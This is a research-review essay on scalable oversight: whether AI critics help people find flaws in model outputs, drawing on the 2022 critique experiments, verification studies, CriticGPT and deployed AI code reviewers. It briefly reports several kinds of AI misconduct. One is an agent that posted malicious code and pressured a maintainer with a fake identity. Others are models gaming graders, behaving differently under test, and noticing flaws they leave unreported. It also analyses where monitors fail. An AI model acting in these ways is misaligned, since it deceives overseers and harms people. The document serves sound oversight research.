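Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from human preferences, is neither clearly an advocate nor clearly a sceptic. According to Wentworth, he expects AI to go well mostly because people will delegate alignment work to it, although at least one reader called this account of his views inaccurate. But in November 2026 Christiano told an audience in Toronto that he sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'*. Field paraphrases him as saying that training gives AI systems an incentive to score highly rather than to help people, and that they are learning to game the grading. His example was a UK AI Security Institute safety test in which an agent running Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code and then used a fake identity to pressure the software's maintainer.

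He also warned that AI systems can tell when they are being tested and already adjust to what they think the evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). A system that behaves better under test could make oversight look more reliable in evaluations than it is in use.

People can expect critique-based oversight to help and still be alarmed about the outcome if they think it will work for a while and then stop. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, attributes roughly this view to Christiano. Better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Leike also expects a limit, and sceptics can accept that AI critics help with weaker systems. Much of the disagreement is therefore about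 how long the method will keep working and whether AI can solve the remaining problems before it stops. Opinions on this differ widely. In an August 2026 debate recorded in gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), Yudkowsky said that aligning superintelligence is more or less beyond current human institutions, and Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the organisation Resolution, signalled strong disagreement.

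### Results that should change minds

The predictions below follow from these arguments, though very few of their proponents have stated them this way. Every row except the one on false alarms assumes that the false-alarm rate stays about the same.

| Quantity | Advocates expect | Sceptics expect | Should move advocates | Should move sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance benefit on easy tasks | Positive | Positive | No benefit even here | Nothing, since both sides expect a benefit |
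| Number of real flaws found with a stronger critic | Rises | Rises at first | No rise even on easy tasks | Nothing on easy tasks, since both sides expect a rise |
| Assistance benefit as the capability gap widens | Grows, and shrinks only late | Shrinks early | It shrinks before models can do useful alignment research | It keeps growing when the policy is far ahead of the evaluator |
| Missed-flaw rate with help | Stays level, or rises long after the unaided rate | Soon catches up with the unaided rate, perhaps suddenly | The two rates converge | It stays level over several generations, for serious flaws too |
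| Wrong acceptances after training against evaluators with help | Fall, even for subtle flaws | Fall for obvious flaws and rise for hidden ones | More hidden flaws get through as training goes on | Hidden flaws become rarer too, judged by independent ground truth |
| False-alarm rate | Rises where the policy can't justify its work, at a bearable cost | Rises until evaluators reject most good work or simply trust the assistant | Evaluators can keep flaws out only by rejecting most good work | It stays low while detection holds up |
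| Real flaws that evaluators confirm once shown | Nearly all | Fewer as the gap widens | Evaluators dismiss real flaws even with ample time | Non-experts confirm flaws that only experts could find |
| Discriminator-critique gap | Small, and shrinks with better training | Persists or grows | It grows as models improve | It closes on hard tasks |
| Critique-to-generation ratio, compared in log-odds | Critique keeps its lead | Critique loses its lead on hard tasks | The lead disappears as models improve | The lead holds on tasks beyond the evaluator |

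Many encouraging findings belong in the first two rows. Yudkowsky and Wentworth have no reason to be surprised that critics help people find mistakes in short summaries, or that a program can check a formal proof. Failure on such tasks would be more informative than success. Leike makes the same point when he compares current AI to a game's easy mode, where losing would be a bad sign but winning doesn't show that people will win on hard mode. Still, he became much more optimistic about recursive reward modeling after the summary experiment, because he had expected helping evaluators to be harder.

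Counterexamples to the advocates' view are also unlikely to surface by chance. If a real flaw is too subtle for people to confirm even after a critic explains it, they will probably record it as a false alarm, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence that there are none. Researchers can find such flaws where something other than the evaluator's opinion shows whether a flaw is real. For example, if reviewers reject a critic's account of a security hole and someone then uses the hole to break in, the critic was right. Researchers can also measure how long people take to confirm real flaws. If the time grows from minutes to days as models improve, people are approaching the limit of what they can check, even if they still reach the right verdict.

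In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike said that nobody yet knew how valuable the proposed oversight methods were, and that he wanted to build prototypes and see how well they work. Yudkowsky would be harder to persuade by experiment, because he expects the worst behaviour to appear only once a system is capable enough to be dangerous. Good results on weaker models could count against his claim that people can't check work beyond their own ability, but they would provide almost no evidence against his expectation about dangerous systems.

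## Whether models critique as well as they generate and judge

Advocates and sceptics disagree about whether AI critics can keep up with the models they criticise. Saunders and colleagues tried to measure this in 2022. Their models were weak by today's standards, but their method separates three skills that are easy to confuse: producing an answer, telling whether an answer is flawed, and explaining the flaw.

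### Critiques of short summaries

The main task was topic-based summarization, in which a model summarizes one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. Contractors wrote more than 6,000 questions and summaries based on over 2,000 short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages. In one story, the narrator admires a king who turns out to be Steve, a character in the video game Minecraft. The sample summary places the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that it should mention the video game.

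Saunders and colleagues used contractors' examples to train five models of differing ability. Each model learned to write summaries, judge whether a summary has a flaw, write critiques, judge whether a critique is helpful, and revise summaries. Because the same model learned every task, it should have been able to draw on the same information when critiquing as when writing. The five models had different training data, so Saunders and colleagues ranked them by how well they predicted the contractors' text after this training rather than by size.

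The best of the five models then helped people look for flaws in summaries. Six contractors worked on each question, each under a different condition. The summary came from the model, from a person trying to write a good one, or from the same person trying to mislead, and the contractor read it either alone or with eight critiques from the model. Contractors found about 50% more flaws with the critiques. They found at least one flaw in 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% without help, and their average rating of the model's summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. In an earlier trial, readers reported 0.74 flaws per summary alone, 1.06 with four critiques and 1.31 with eight.

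Readers could also report more flaws by accepting bad critiques. The misleading summaries control for this, because their writers later checked whether readers had found the planted flaw. The rise in detection reported earlier, from 27% to 45%, comes from these summaries. Each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so the gain is roughly two and a half times its own standard error. The gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

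Contractors judged the model's critiques helpful less often than critiques written by other contractors, and the model had learned to criticise from the same pool of people that it later assisted. Saunders and colleagues describe this as using the model to make their contractors more careful. This is useful, but it does not show what happens when the critic and the writer both improve.

### Harder errors and better critics

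Saunders and colleagues had each of five models critique its own summaries and those of the other four. The share of summaries in which contractors found no flaw was below 15% for the weakest models and above 30% for the strongest. For the summaries that did have a flaw, the researchers counted how often the critic's comment was helpful.

In the grid of critics and writers, a given critic produced helpful critiques less often as the writer became stronger, but stronger critics produced them more often for a given writer. When models criticised their own work, the improvement in the critic outweighed the added difficulty, so better models criticised their own errors more successfully.

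This is the most encouraging result in the 2022 experiment, and assistance needs this pattern in order to scale. But Saunders and colleagues found the trend less consistent on four artificial tasks and saw no strong reason to think it was fundamental. The training data also contained more critiques of the larger models' summaries, though they thought this had little effect. The result also concerns only how well the model critiques. People still had to recognise which critiques were helpful, and on short summaries they could do so by looking at the text.

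Saunders and colleagues also tested whether models could use critiques to revise their own summaries. The larger models could, but only when they used the best of several critiques, and the smallest gained almost nothing. Asking a large model for several direct rewrites and keeping the best may have worked even better. Critiques are therefore not always the most efficient way for a model to improve its own answers, but they are particularly useful because a person can check them.

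### Generating, judging and explaining

Saunders and colleagues used their generator-discriminator-critique (GDC) method to look for flaws that a model recognises but can't explain. The method compares how well a model generates, judges and critiques answers by measuring the quality of the answer that each skill would select.

Suppose the model writes two summaries of the story about King Steve. One says the story takes place in a medieval kingdom, and the other adds that the kingdom is in Minecraft. The generator score, G, is the average quality of a single answer, equivalent to choosing between the two at random. For the discriminator score, D, the model estimates how likely each answer is to have a flaw, and the method keeps the answer with the lower estimate. For the critique score, C, the model critiques each answer. A person judges whether each critique is valid and how serious the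 flaw is, and the method keeps the answer with the less serious flaw.

If the model rates the first summary as more likely to be flawed, D selects the better summary. But the model might criticize only a clumsy phrase in the first summary and a missing detail about the narrator in the second. The person may then keep the worse summary, because the critiques don't convey the difference the model detected.

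This example uses invented numbers to show how the scores work over many questions. Assume half of the model's answers are sound. In a quarter of pairs both answers are sound, in another quarter both are flawed, and in the remaining half one is sound and the other is flawed. If the discriminator picks the sound answer in 80% of those mixed pairs and using critiques leads to it in 60%, the scores are as follows.

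| Score | How the method chooses an answer | Sound answers chosen |
|---|---|---|
| G | At random | 50% |
| D | By the model's estimate that the answer is flawed | 25% + 0.8 × 50% = 65% |
| C | By a person's view of the model's critiques | 25% + 0.6 × 50% = 55% |

Even a perfect judge would reach only 75%, because both answers are flawed in a quarter of the pairs.

The GD gap, D − G, is 15 points in this example. The model can therefore tell some of its poor answers from its good ones, so developers could improve its output by having it sort its answers. The GC gap, C − G, is 5 points and measures how much people could improve the output by relying on critiques. If the GC gap were negative, the critiques would steer people towards worse answers, and a policy trained on those people's verdicts would learn to give answers that looked good without being good.

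The CD gap, D − C, is 10 points. It matters most for oversight because it estimates how much the model detects without explaining. A specific critique gives the evaluator something to verify, which a mere warning that something is wrong does not.

### The gaps in 2022

The GD and GC gaps were positive throughout, except where a model could not do the task at all. On summaries, both may have grown slightly with model scale. The CD gap on summaries was also positive and stayed about the same from the weakest model to the strongest, so although larger models criticised better than smaller ones, they came no closer to explaining everything they could detect.

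The CD gap varied across the artificial tasks, for which a program supplied the correct verdict on every answer and critique. It was positive for 3-SAT, the logic puzzle in which a critique names one false clause. It was negative for adding six-digit numbers and for RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions, meaning that critiques selected better answers than the model's own estimates did. As models grew, the gap may have shrunk on most of the artificial tasks but widened on RACE.

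A critique score can exceed a discriminator score because the two tests differ slightly. When the model names a digit it thinks is wrong, the program confirms or rejects the claim, so even a critique the model has little confidence in can improve its score if it happens to be right. The discriminator gets no such correction. Saunders and colleagues regard this as a real advantage of keeping a person involved. They also give the example of a security hole that no human knows about. A discriminator trained on human labels would learn to approve code containing it, but a critic might describe the hole in a way that people could confirm.

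The CD gap can also overstate how often a model detects a flaw but fails to explain it. A discriminator may mark a summary down because it recognises the style of a contractor who tends to write poor ones, without detecting any flaw. Such clues may account for part of the gap on summaries, and they are absent from the artificial tasks.

People chose better answers when they saw eight critiques of each answer instead of one, but they still seemed to fall short of the discriminator. Another test measured how well the largest model could tell honest summaries from misleading ones. The model's direct estimate of whether a summary was flawed was more accurate than a score based on its most convincing critique. Generating more critiques made the score more accurate, but its accuracy appeared to level off below that of the direct estimate.

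### Why a lasting gap would limit oversight

Suppose an evaluator can no longer find any flaws alone and relies entirely on an assistant's critiques. If the assistant recognises 80% of flawed outputs but can explain the flaw in only 60%, the evaluator misses at least 40%. If the next assistant recognises 95% and explains 75%, that minimum falls to 25%, so oversight can improve for a while even if the gap between recognising and explaining flaws stays at 20 points. But recognition cannot exceed 100%, so if the gap never narrows, the evaluator will always miss at least 20% of flawed outputs, however capable the assistant is.

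Training could then widen the gap. It mainly removes the flaws that evaluators catch, so more of the remaining ones would be flaws that models recognise but can't explain, and assistance would stop improving. The evaluator could catch more flaws by rejecting everything the assistant warns about, with or without a reason, but would then be copying the assistant's judgement.

The 2022 figures can't show whether this will happen. Saunders and colleagues used only supervised training, in which a model imitates human examples, so their critics were unlikely to write anything that a contractor wouldn't have written. The researchers did not know whether the favourable trend in self-critique would hold if both the writer and the critic were trained with reinforcement learning. The summaries were also easy to judge.

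The summary task also lacked firm ground truth. The GDC scores depended on contractors' opinions of the answers, and contractors agreed only about 75% of the time when they compared two answers or two critiques. If they all overlook the same kind of flaw, G, D and C are all wrong in the same direction, which can make the gaps between them look small.

### Stronger generators and the models that check them

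Most later experiments test whether a model can judge an answer correctly, which is the skill D measures, but do not score its explanation. They strongly support one of the 2022 findings, that a stronger model's errors are harder to catch.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models solve problems and check one another's solutions. The problems included 2,347 in mathematics, 1,196 that tested knowledge and 901 that tested reasoning in ordinary language. To make the comparison fair, they measured error detection only on problems that every model had got wrong at least once. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker solver, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. In all three subject areas, nearly every checker caught a smaller share of the errors made by stronger solvers.

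Checkers also accepted slightly more correct solutions when the solver was stronger, so part of the change may be a greater willingness to approve anything that looks competent. But the errors also differed. Weak models often contradicted themselves, which gave the checker an obvious reason to reject the solution. Strong models tended to make a mistake early, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. A separate model that searched the solutions for surface errors found fewer as the solvers improved.

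Overall, models that solved more problems also checked solutions more accurately, but on the hardest mathematics problems checking accuracy levelled off at around 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o's advantage over a small Qwen model as a checker also shrank when the solver was strong, because both checkers missed most of the errors.

Song and colleagues found the same two opposing effects that appeared in the 2022 grid. Filtering the generator's answers helped more as the checker became more capable and the generator stayed fixed, but less as the generator became more capable and the checker stayed fixed. The pattern therefore extends beyond summaries and OpenAI's models.

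A fixed checker's performance can also fall sharply when the test gets harder. *Hard2Verify* (2025) collects leading models' answers to recent, open-ended mathematics questions. People spent over 500 hours checking the individual steps of these answers. One specialised checker had scored 78.3 for locating errors on an older test, ProcessBench, the best result at the time, but it scored 37.3 on the new one. Both the problems and the models that answered them had changed, so the drop can't be attributed to stronger models alone, though overseers would face both changes together.

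### When the checker improves as well

The other 2022 finding, that a model's self-critique improves faster than its errors get harder to critique, has held up less consistently. The rise that Song and colleagues found in the relative gain from self-checking, described earlier, supports it. But the smallest models gained nothing, and the study tested only base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions or reason at length.

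In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models, including newer reasoning models. They measured how much accuracy would rise if a model kept producing solutions until the checker accepted one. For instance, if a model is right 60% of the time and 75% of the solutions the checker accepts are right, the gain is 15 percentage points. Models gained least when they checked their own work, and more accurate models did not gain more. Stronger solvers were more likely to approve wrong solutions that they or a model of the same family had produced, but slightly less likely to approve wrong solutions from other families.

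Part of the explanation is that reasoning models already check their work as they go. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 and 73% of those by DeepSeek's models, but in only 1–2% of those by the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5. A separate check adds little when the model has already corrected the errors it can recognise. This would reconcile the result with Song and colleagues', since the older families did gain from checking themselves.

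A small gain from self-checking therefore doesn't show that reasoning models have become worse at recognising errors. It is still discouraging for oversight, because the remaining errors are largely ones the model's own checks missed, and a second copy of the model will probably miss them too.

A checker from a different model family than the solver should miss different errors. Lu and colleagues found that training in reasoning made models better at checking other families' work but worse at checking their own. They also found that a checker accepted more wrong solutions when its own solutions resembled the solver's. But checkers that differ from the solver may be getting harder to find. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) grouped 130 models by ability and compared each with models of similar ability from other developers. Models in the more capable groups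 made more similar mistakes.

Some evidence is more favourable to models that work together as writer and critic. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tested a setup in which one role produced a solution and the other explained what was wrong with it, over several rounds. This worked less well than supervision with the correct answers, but the gap was substantially smaller in larger models. The setup is closer to the 2022 experiment than a plain verdict is, because the feedback has to be specific enough to guide a revision. However, the largest model reported to come near the results of supervision with correct answers had only 12 billion parameters.

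Developers can also train the checking skill deliberately. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model trained alternately to write and to check mathematical proofs. Adding a second check on whether the reported problems were real greatly reduced false alarms. As proofs became harder to judge, the developers used more computation to check them and trained the checker further on the verdicts, without new human labels. The paper shows one way to keep a checker improving alongside a generator, but not whether the share of the generator's newest errors that the checker misses stays level.

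### Tasks where checking has little advantage

The relation between generating and checking also depends on the subject. Song and colleagues asked models factual questions and let them filter their own answers. The largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% correctly, and filtering changed that by less than one percentage point. A model that doesn't know a fact usually can't tell whether its guess is right. Lu and colleagues likewise found larger gains in mathematics and logic than in subjects that require specialised knowledge.

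A check that is easy in the complexity-theory sense may still be beyond a model. Song and colleagues tested four Qwen-2 models on small Sudoku puzzles, where checking a grid only requires looking for repeated numbers. The three smaller models gained essentially nothing from checking their own answers. The largest solved only 9% of the puzzles, but using its own checks to filter its answers raised its accuracy by 17 points. Across these four models, scale improved checking far more than generation, as advocates of AI-assisted oversight would hope.

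After a fact is updated, models can become worse at judging answers than at generating them. Davidson and colleagues taught models an invented fact and then trained them on a new version of it. The models switched to giving the new answer, but when asked whether the old answer was correct, they still said yes. They accepted both versions, even though the two were incompatible. An assistant with this problem would write an up-to-date report but also approve an outdated one.

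### Whether newer models can name the flaw

None of these experiments repeats the GDC method, and a correct verdict doesn't show that the checker could tell an evaluator what is wrong. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested the two skills separately in *FindTheFlaws*. They assembled sound and flawed solutions in medicine, science, mathematics, programming, law and Lojban, a constructed language with a strictly logical grammar. Experts marked or described the flaws. Models had to say whether each solution was flawed and, if so, identify the error. Another model judged whether their description matched the expert's.

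The table gives the best result by any model on each task, so the two figures in a row may come from different models.

| Material | F1 score for telling sound from flawed | Share of flaws named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 0.94 | 80% |
| Graduate-level science | 0.80 | 69% |
| Questions based on theorems | 0.87 | 87% |
| Arguments about Python programs | 0.97 | 77% |
| Sentences about Lojban | 0.90 | 87% |
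| Sentences about surgery | 0.94 | 82% |

Subtracting one column from the other would not give a CD gap, because the F1 score also reflects how well models recognise sound solutions, and the share of flaws named does not. Comparing the models is more informative. On the science questions, GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude Opus 4 were about equally good at telling flawed solutions from sound ones, but GPT-4o was worse at naming the flaw. Two assistants with similarly accurate verdicts may therefore differ greatly in how much they help an evaluator. The two newer models' better results suggest that the gap between detecting and explaining flaws isn't fixed, although three models from two companies are too few to establish a trend.

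Some apparent failures may be disagreements about where a flaw begins. Recchia and colleagues gave the model o3 both the correct and the flawed solutions to the science questions, labelled as such, and its account of the first error matched the expert's only 79% of the time. The best model without this information reached 69%, so the true shortfall may be closer to 10 points than to 31.

The hardest test used arguments that reached the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons. An evaluator who relied on one would decide correctly but learn nothing true about the program. The best model identified the problem in only 40% of cases. Human experts identified it in 26%, which could mean that the errors were subtle or that the reference explanations were ambiguous. Scoring only the final verdict would have hidden this difficulty.

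Skill at answering questions doesn't guarantee skill at criticising answers either. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which tests reasoning about sound recordings, found that models that were better at one tended to be better at the other, with clear exceptions. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B answered fairly accurately but was a much weaker critic, while two small Gemma models were competitive critics despite more moderate accuracy. A developer who chose a critic by how accurately it answers questions could easily choose a weak one.

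### Flaws that models notice but don't report

Reasoning models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which makes part of the gap between detecting and explaining a flaw visible. *RPCBench* (2026) tests whether models asked for recommendations object to a faulty premise in the request. In 6,625 of 31,172 responses from seven models (21%), the model identified the faulty premise in its reasoning but did not mention it in its final answer. An overseer who could read the reasoning would have learned of the flaw in these cases.

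*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes models that make a mistake in their reasoning, never mention it, and still give a corrected final answer. Asking a model about its internal state may not reveal what it has detected. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) cites an experiment by Lindsey (2025), who inserted representations of known concepts into models' internal states and then asked the models about those states. The most capable models succeeded in only about 20% of trials, even under the best conditions.

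Some of this hidden ability may still be recoverable. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism* found a pattern of internal activity associated with silent correction. Strengthening that pattern made the models better at identifying mistakes, and weakening it made them worse. If the same method also produced explanations that people could check, it would narrow the CD gap without requiring a more knowledgeable critic.

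## Code review with AI critics, in experiments and in daily use

Code is a good place to test whether critics help people, because a reviewer can often settle a dispute by running the program. CriticGPT, the model that spotted the hole in the /safedir check, was the first large attempt, but it is now dated. OpenAI built it in 2024 from GPT-4-family models, and it reviewed short pieces of Python rather than whole projects. Since then, software companies have begun using AI reviewers routinely, which has produced far more data but much less reliable ground truth.

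### Planted bugs and paid reviewers

McAleese and colleagues needed known bugs to score a critic, so they paid contractors to insert a subtle bug into a program written by ChatGPT and describe it as if they had just found it in a review. In one example, ChatGPT had written a function that creates n empty lists. The contractor substituted a shorter expression that looks equivalent but repeats one list n times, so adding an item to any of them adds it to all. The contractors also had access to a critic and were supposed to check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. This made the bugs noticeably harder for both the researchers and the models to find.

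The same contractor then ranked four critiques of the altered program, three by models and one based on the contractor's own description of the bug. A reward model learned to predict these rankings, and CriticGPT was trained to score well on it. Contractors agreed with one another less when they compared critiques of programs without planted bugs, and critics trained only on those comparisons did much worse in automated tests.

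The human reviewers came from the pool of people who rated answers for ChatGPT's training. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about 50 minutes per review. They could run the code, consult manuals and decline tasks, though they declined only 4%.

CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than these reviewers did. On natural errors, which ChatGPT had made by itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. McAleese and colleagues thought the reviewers did worse mainly because they wrote fewer comments, and secondarily because they had gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries. They thought some people could surely have outperformed the models.

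Contractors had already noticed every natural error in the test, so the 63% figure doesn't cover errors that people tend to miss. The planted bugs were harder to spot, but neither set could include a bug too subtle for any contractor to notice or invent.

CriticGPT also found problems in ChatGPT's training data, most of which wasn't code. The researchers ran it on answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of these cases the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers again without critiques, the ratings were similarly low only 6% of the time.

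The 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, so it doesn't show that critiques quadruple the number of problems people find. If the critic flagged a quarter of all the answers, for example, 24% of those would be 6% of the total, the same yield as the unaided second look. The critic would still have saved three quarters of the reviewing. The result is good evidence that a critic can pick out which answers people should review, but weaker evidence that its critiques help people find more problems in those answers.

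The researchers also compared training a critic with building a bigger model. They trained models of many sizes and found that larger ones missed fewer planted bugs, with or without special training as critics. Extrapolating from ordinary ChatGPT models, they estimated that such a model would need about 30 times more pretraining compute to match CriticGPT. They call this extrapolation naive, and it applies to planted bugs, the kind CriticGPT was trained on.

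### More bugs found, or fewer false claims

Critics that report more problems tend to find more of the real ones but also make more false claims. Researchers measure this trade-off with recall, the share of real flaws that a critic finds, and precision, the share of its claims that are true. Suppose 100 programs have one bug each. A critic that makes two comments on each program and finds 50 of the bugs has a recall of 50% and a precision of 25%. If it makes five comments on each program and finds 70 bugs, recall rises to 70% and precision falls to 14%.

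McAleese and colleagues built a control for this into CriticGPT. It generates 28 candidate critiques and keeps the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + bonus × number of passages criticised

A larger bonus favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also invent more. CriticGPT did better on this trade-off than a ChatGPT model trained with a similar amount of computation, but it still invented bugs and made trivial complaints at a high rate. Nobody knows which balance is best for training a policy, because McAleese and colleagues thought it too expensive to train models with and without critics and compare them.

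The experiment also tested teams of contractors and CriticGPT. The contractors started from CriticGPT's critique, pre-filled on their form, and could delete, edit or add comments. The teams' critiques were more comprehensive than those of people working alone. They were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own critiques, but they contained fewer false claims. At a given level of comprehensiveness, the teams were more precise than CriticGPT alone at any setting.

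Contractors mostly filtered the critic's comments, deleting them often and adding their own less often. Filtering can lower the false-alarm rate, but it can't catch bugs the critic missed, so the team's missed-flaw rate depends almost entirely on the critic. The team can even miss more bugs than the critic alone if the person deletes comments about real ones. The design encouraged contractors to filter rather than search, because people given a finished list have less reason to look for more bugs than people starting without one.

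Filtering is still valuable as long as the person can tell true claims from false ones, but the experiment can't show how long that will last. Contractors from the same pool decided which claims counted as invented, so deleting a comment about a real bug that none of them could understand would have looked like a gain in precision.

### OpenAI's reviewer at work

By late 2025 OpenAI had put a successor to CriticGPT into daily use. The new Codex reviewer can read the whole project and run code, whereas CriticGPT saw only a question and an answer. Trębacz and colleagues reported in December 2025 that it checks every pull request (a proposed change to a shared codebase) at OpenAI. By October it was also reviewing more than 100,000 a day from outside the company.

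Given only the changed lines, GPT-5 found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. When it could look up how the rest of the program used those lines, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Some of the trade-off between precision and recall therefore comes from missing information, and better tools can reduce it.

The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely by itself. Of those comments, 46% led the author to change the code, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer remains similarly effective on both kinds of pull request and that oversight is not meaningfully weakening.

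In a second, less reassuring test, the researchers collected problems that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, then measured how many GPT-5.1-Codex could find with different thinking budgets. Even with a small budget, it found a large share of the serious ones. But its recall was consistently lower on code written by Codex than on human-written code, and fell faster on Codex's code as the budget shrank.

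The bugs in Codex's code may be harder to find. If so, extra thinking partly compensates, and reviewing will take more resources as models write more code. Trębacz and colleagues raise the possibility that the two sets of known problems also differ in other ways. Either way, the test contains only problems that an earlier reviewer found, so recall would not fall if stronger models wrote bugs that every reviewer in the series missed.

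### Why an edit is not a verdict

When an author changes the code after a comment, the comment was probably useful, but it may not have been correct. An author may make a harmless change because complying is quicker than arguing, or may let Codex make the edit, as OpenAI's engineers often do. Authors also dismiss correct comments. In a talk about the reviewer, Trębacz said that even very experienced engineers hired to grade its comments found it hard to judge comments on code they didn't maintain.

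The difference between 46% and 53% is therefore ambiguous. The reviewer may be wrong more often about code written by Codex, or people who had Codex write the code may know it less well and ignore good advice.

More importantly, the edit rate leaves out every bug the reviewer didn't comment on. Suppose one version of a reviewer makes 100 comments, 50 of which lead to edits, and the next version makes 20, 16 of which do. The edit rate rises from 50% to 80%, but the number of problems fixed falls by about two thirds. A company that tunes its reviewer for precision, as OpenAI does, should expect some shift of this kind even if the underlying model is improving.

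Bugs that surface later are a better guide because they don't depend on anyone's opinion of a comment. Trębacz and colleagues say they have seen fewer merged changes that later needed a bug fix. This is encouraging, but the measure counts only bugs that cause visible problems, and a security hole can go unnoticed for years.

### When writer and reviewer are the same model

In Codex, the same model writes and reviews code. If it is wrong about how a library behaves, it can write code that depends on the mistake and then approve that code for the same reason. None of the deployment figures would reveal this, because the pull request would be counted among the 64% on which the reviewer made no comment.

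If that 64% grows as the shared model improves, it could be because the writer is making fewer mistakes or because the reviewer is missing more. The comparison with human-written code helps a little, since the mistakes in that code don't come from the shared model, but people and models also work on different tasks.

Running code can help a reviewer catch errors it shares with the writer, because a failed test can contradict a belief they both hold. *VeriHarness* (2026), which describes a system for checking long pieces of work such as reports and spreadsheets, makes checking against outside evidence its main principle. Most earlier methods compare several attempts by a model and so depend on what the model already believes. *VeriHarness* has the model look for outside evidence on claims where its attempts disagree and challenge the claims on which they all agree. Challenging the agreed claims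 matters more for shared blind spots, because a mistake that the model makes every time produces no disagreement.

In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) found 928 conversations in open-source projects in which an AI agent reviewed code written by an AI agent. In 94% of them, the agent was reviewing its own work.

### What developers do with AI comments

Zhong and colleagues studied 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects, from 2022 to November 2025. They looked for suggestions that contained replacement code and counted one as adopted if the final code moved closer to it. Developers adopted 56.5% of the suggestions made by people and 16.6% of those made by AI agents.

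The other 83.4% were not necessarily wrong. In a sample of 383 rejected AI suggestions that had drawn a reply, 28.7% were incorrect. For another 24%, the developer had fixed the problem differently, so the agent may well have found a real flaw. Others were unnecessary, didn't fit the developer's preferences or were put off until later. Between 85% and 87% of the conversations that an agent started ended with its first comment, without a reply.

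Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, found much more favorable results with a different measure. They took 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers in 341 Python projects hosted on GitHub and checked whether someone had marked each discussion as resolved. Developers had resolved 72.9% of the comments by GitHub's Copilot, 67.2% by Cursor and 54.8% by Codex.

Anyone can mark a discussion as resolved without changing any code, so this measure can overstate how much advice developers take. It can also understate it, because developers sometimes accept advice without marking the discussion as resolved. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions not marked as resolved and found that the developer had accepted the advice in 114 of them. Another 67 involved incorrect suggestions, and 112 involved deliberate design decisions.

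The ranking of the three products is also an unreliable measure of skill, because a product can raise its resolution rate by suggesting easier changes. About 89% of Codex's resolved comments concerned functional defects, meaning code that doesn't work as intended, compared with 18% of Copilot's. Copilot commented on documentation about as often as on functional defects, and a documentation change may take only a few seconds.

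*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury and Ferdous, 2026) measured how often projects merged pull requests written by AI agents. Projects merged 68.4% of those that only people had commented on and 45.2% of those that only automated reviewers had commented on. Chowdhury and Ferdous attribute the gap to noisy comments, because most of the abandoned pull requests had few comments containing keywords for serious problems, such as crashes and security holes. But they examined only abandoned pull requests, so the comments on merged ones may have been just as noisy. The gap may also arise because maintainers spend their time on changes they already want. And a low merge rate would be a good result if the rejected code was bad.

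Companies report better figures for their own tools. Anthropic's code reviewer runs several agents in parallel to look for bugs, checks their findings to remove false alarms, and ranks the rest by severity. According to InfoQ (2026), the share of Anthropic's pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company adopted the tool. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the tool finds something in 84% of changes longer than 1,000 lines and that engineers mark fewer than 1% of its findings as incorrect.

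The results probably differ from those in open-source projects both because the reviewer is better and because the counting is different. An engineer who ignores a doubtful comment hasn't marked it as incorrect. The rise from 16% to 54% means that much more code now receives a substantive comment, but it doesn't measure what share of the bugs those comments catch.

### Wrong patches that pass the tests

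An experiment from November 2026 comes closer to measuring missed flaws. For *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) collected 90 patches (small repairs to a program) that AI agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 passed the tests of a well-known benchmark, but stricter tests and a check against the official repair showed that 55 were wrong. Three Claude models of the same generation then reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort. They could run the code but had no internet access.

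| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted at low effort | Wrong patches accepted at high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

More effort helped all three models, though the difference for Sonnet could be due to chance. At high effort, Opus accepted 25 of the 55 wrong patches and Haiku, a far cheaper model, accepted 28. The stronger reviewer did only slightly better, but with so few patches the experiment could easily have missed a larger difference.

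The reviewers seldom raised false alarms, rejecting sound patches in 27 of 315 reviews (about 9%) across all settings. They rejected too few wrong patches, but when they did reject one, they usually named the defect that the stricter test had exposed, which is what a human evaluator would need.

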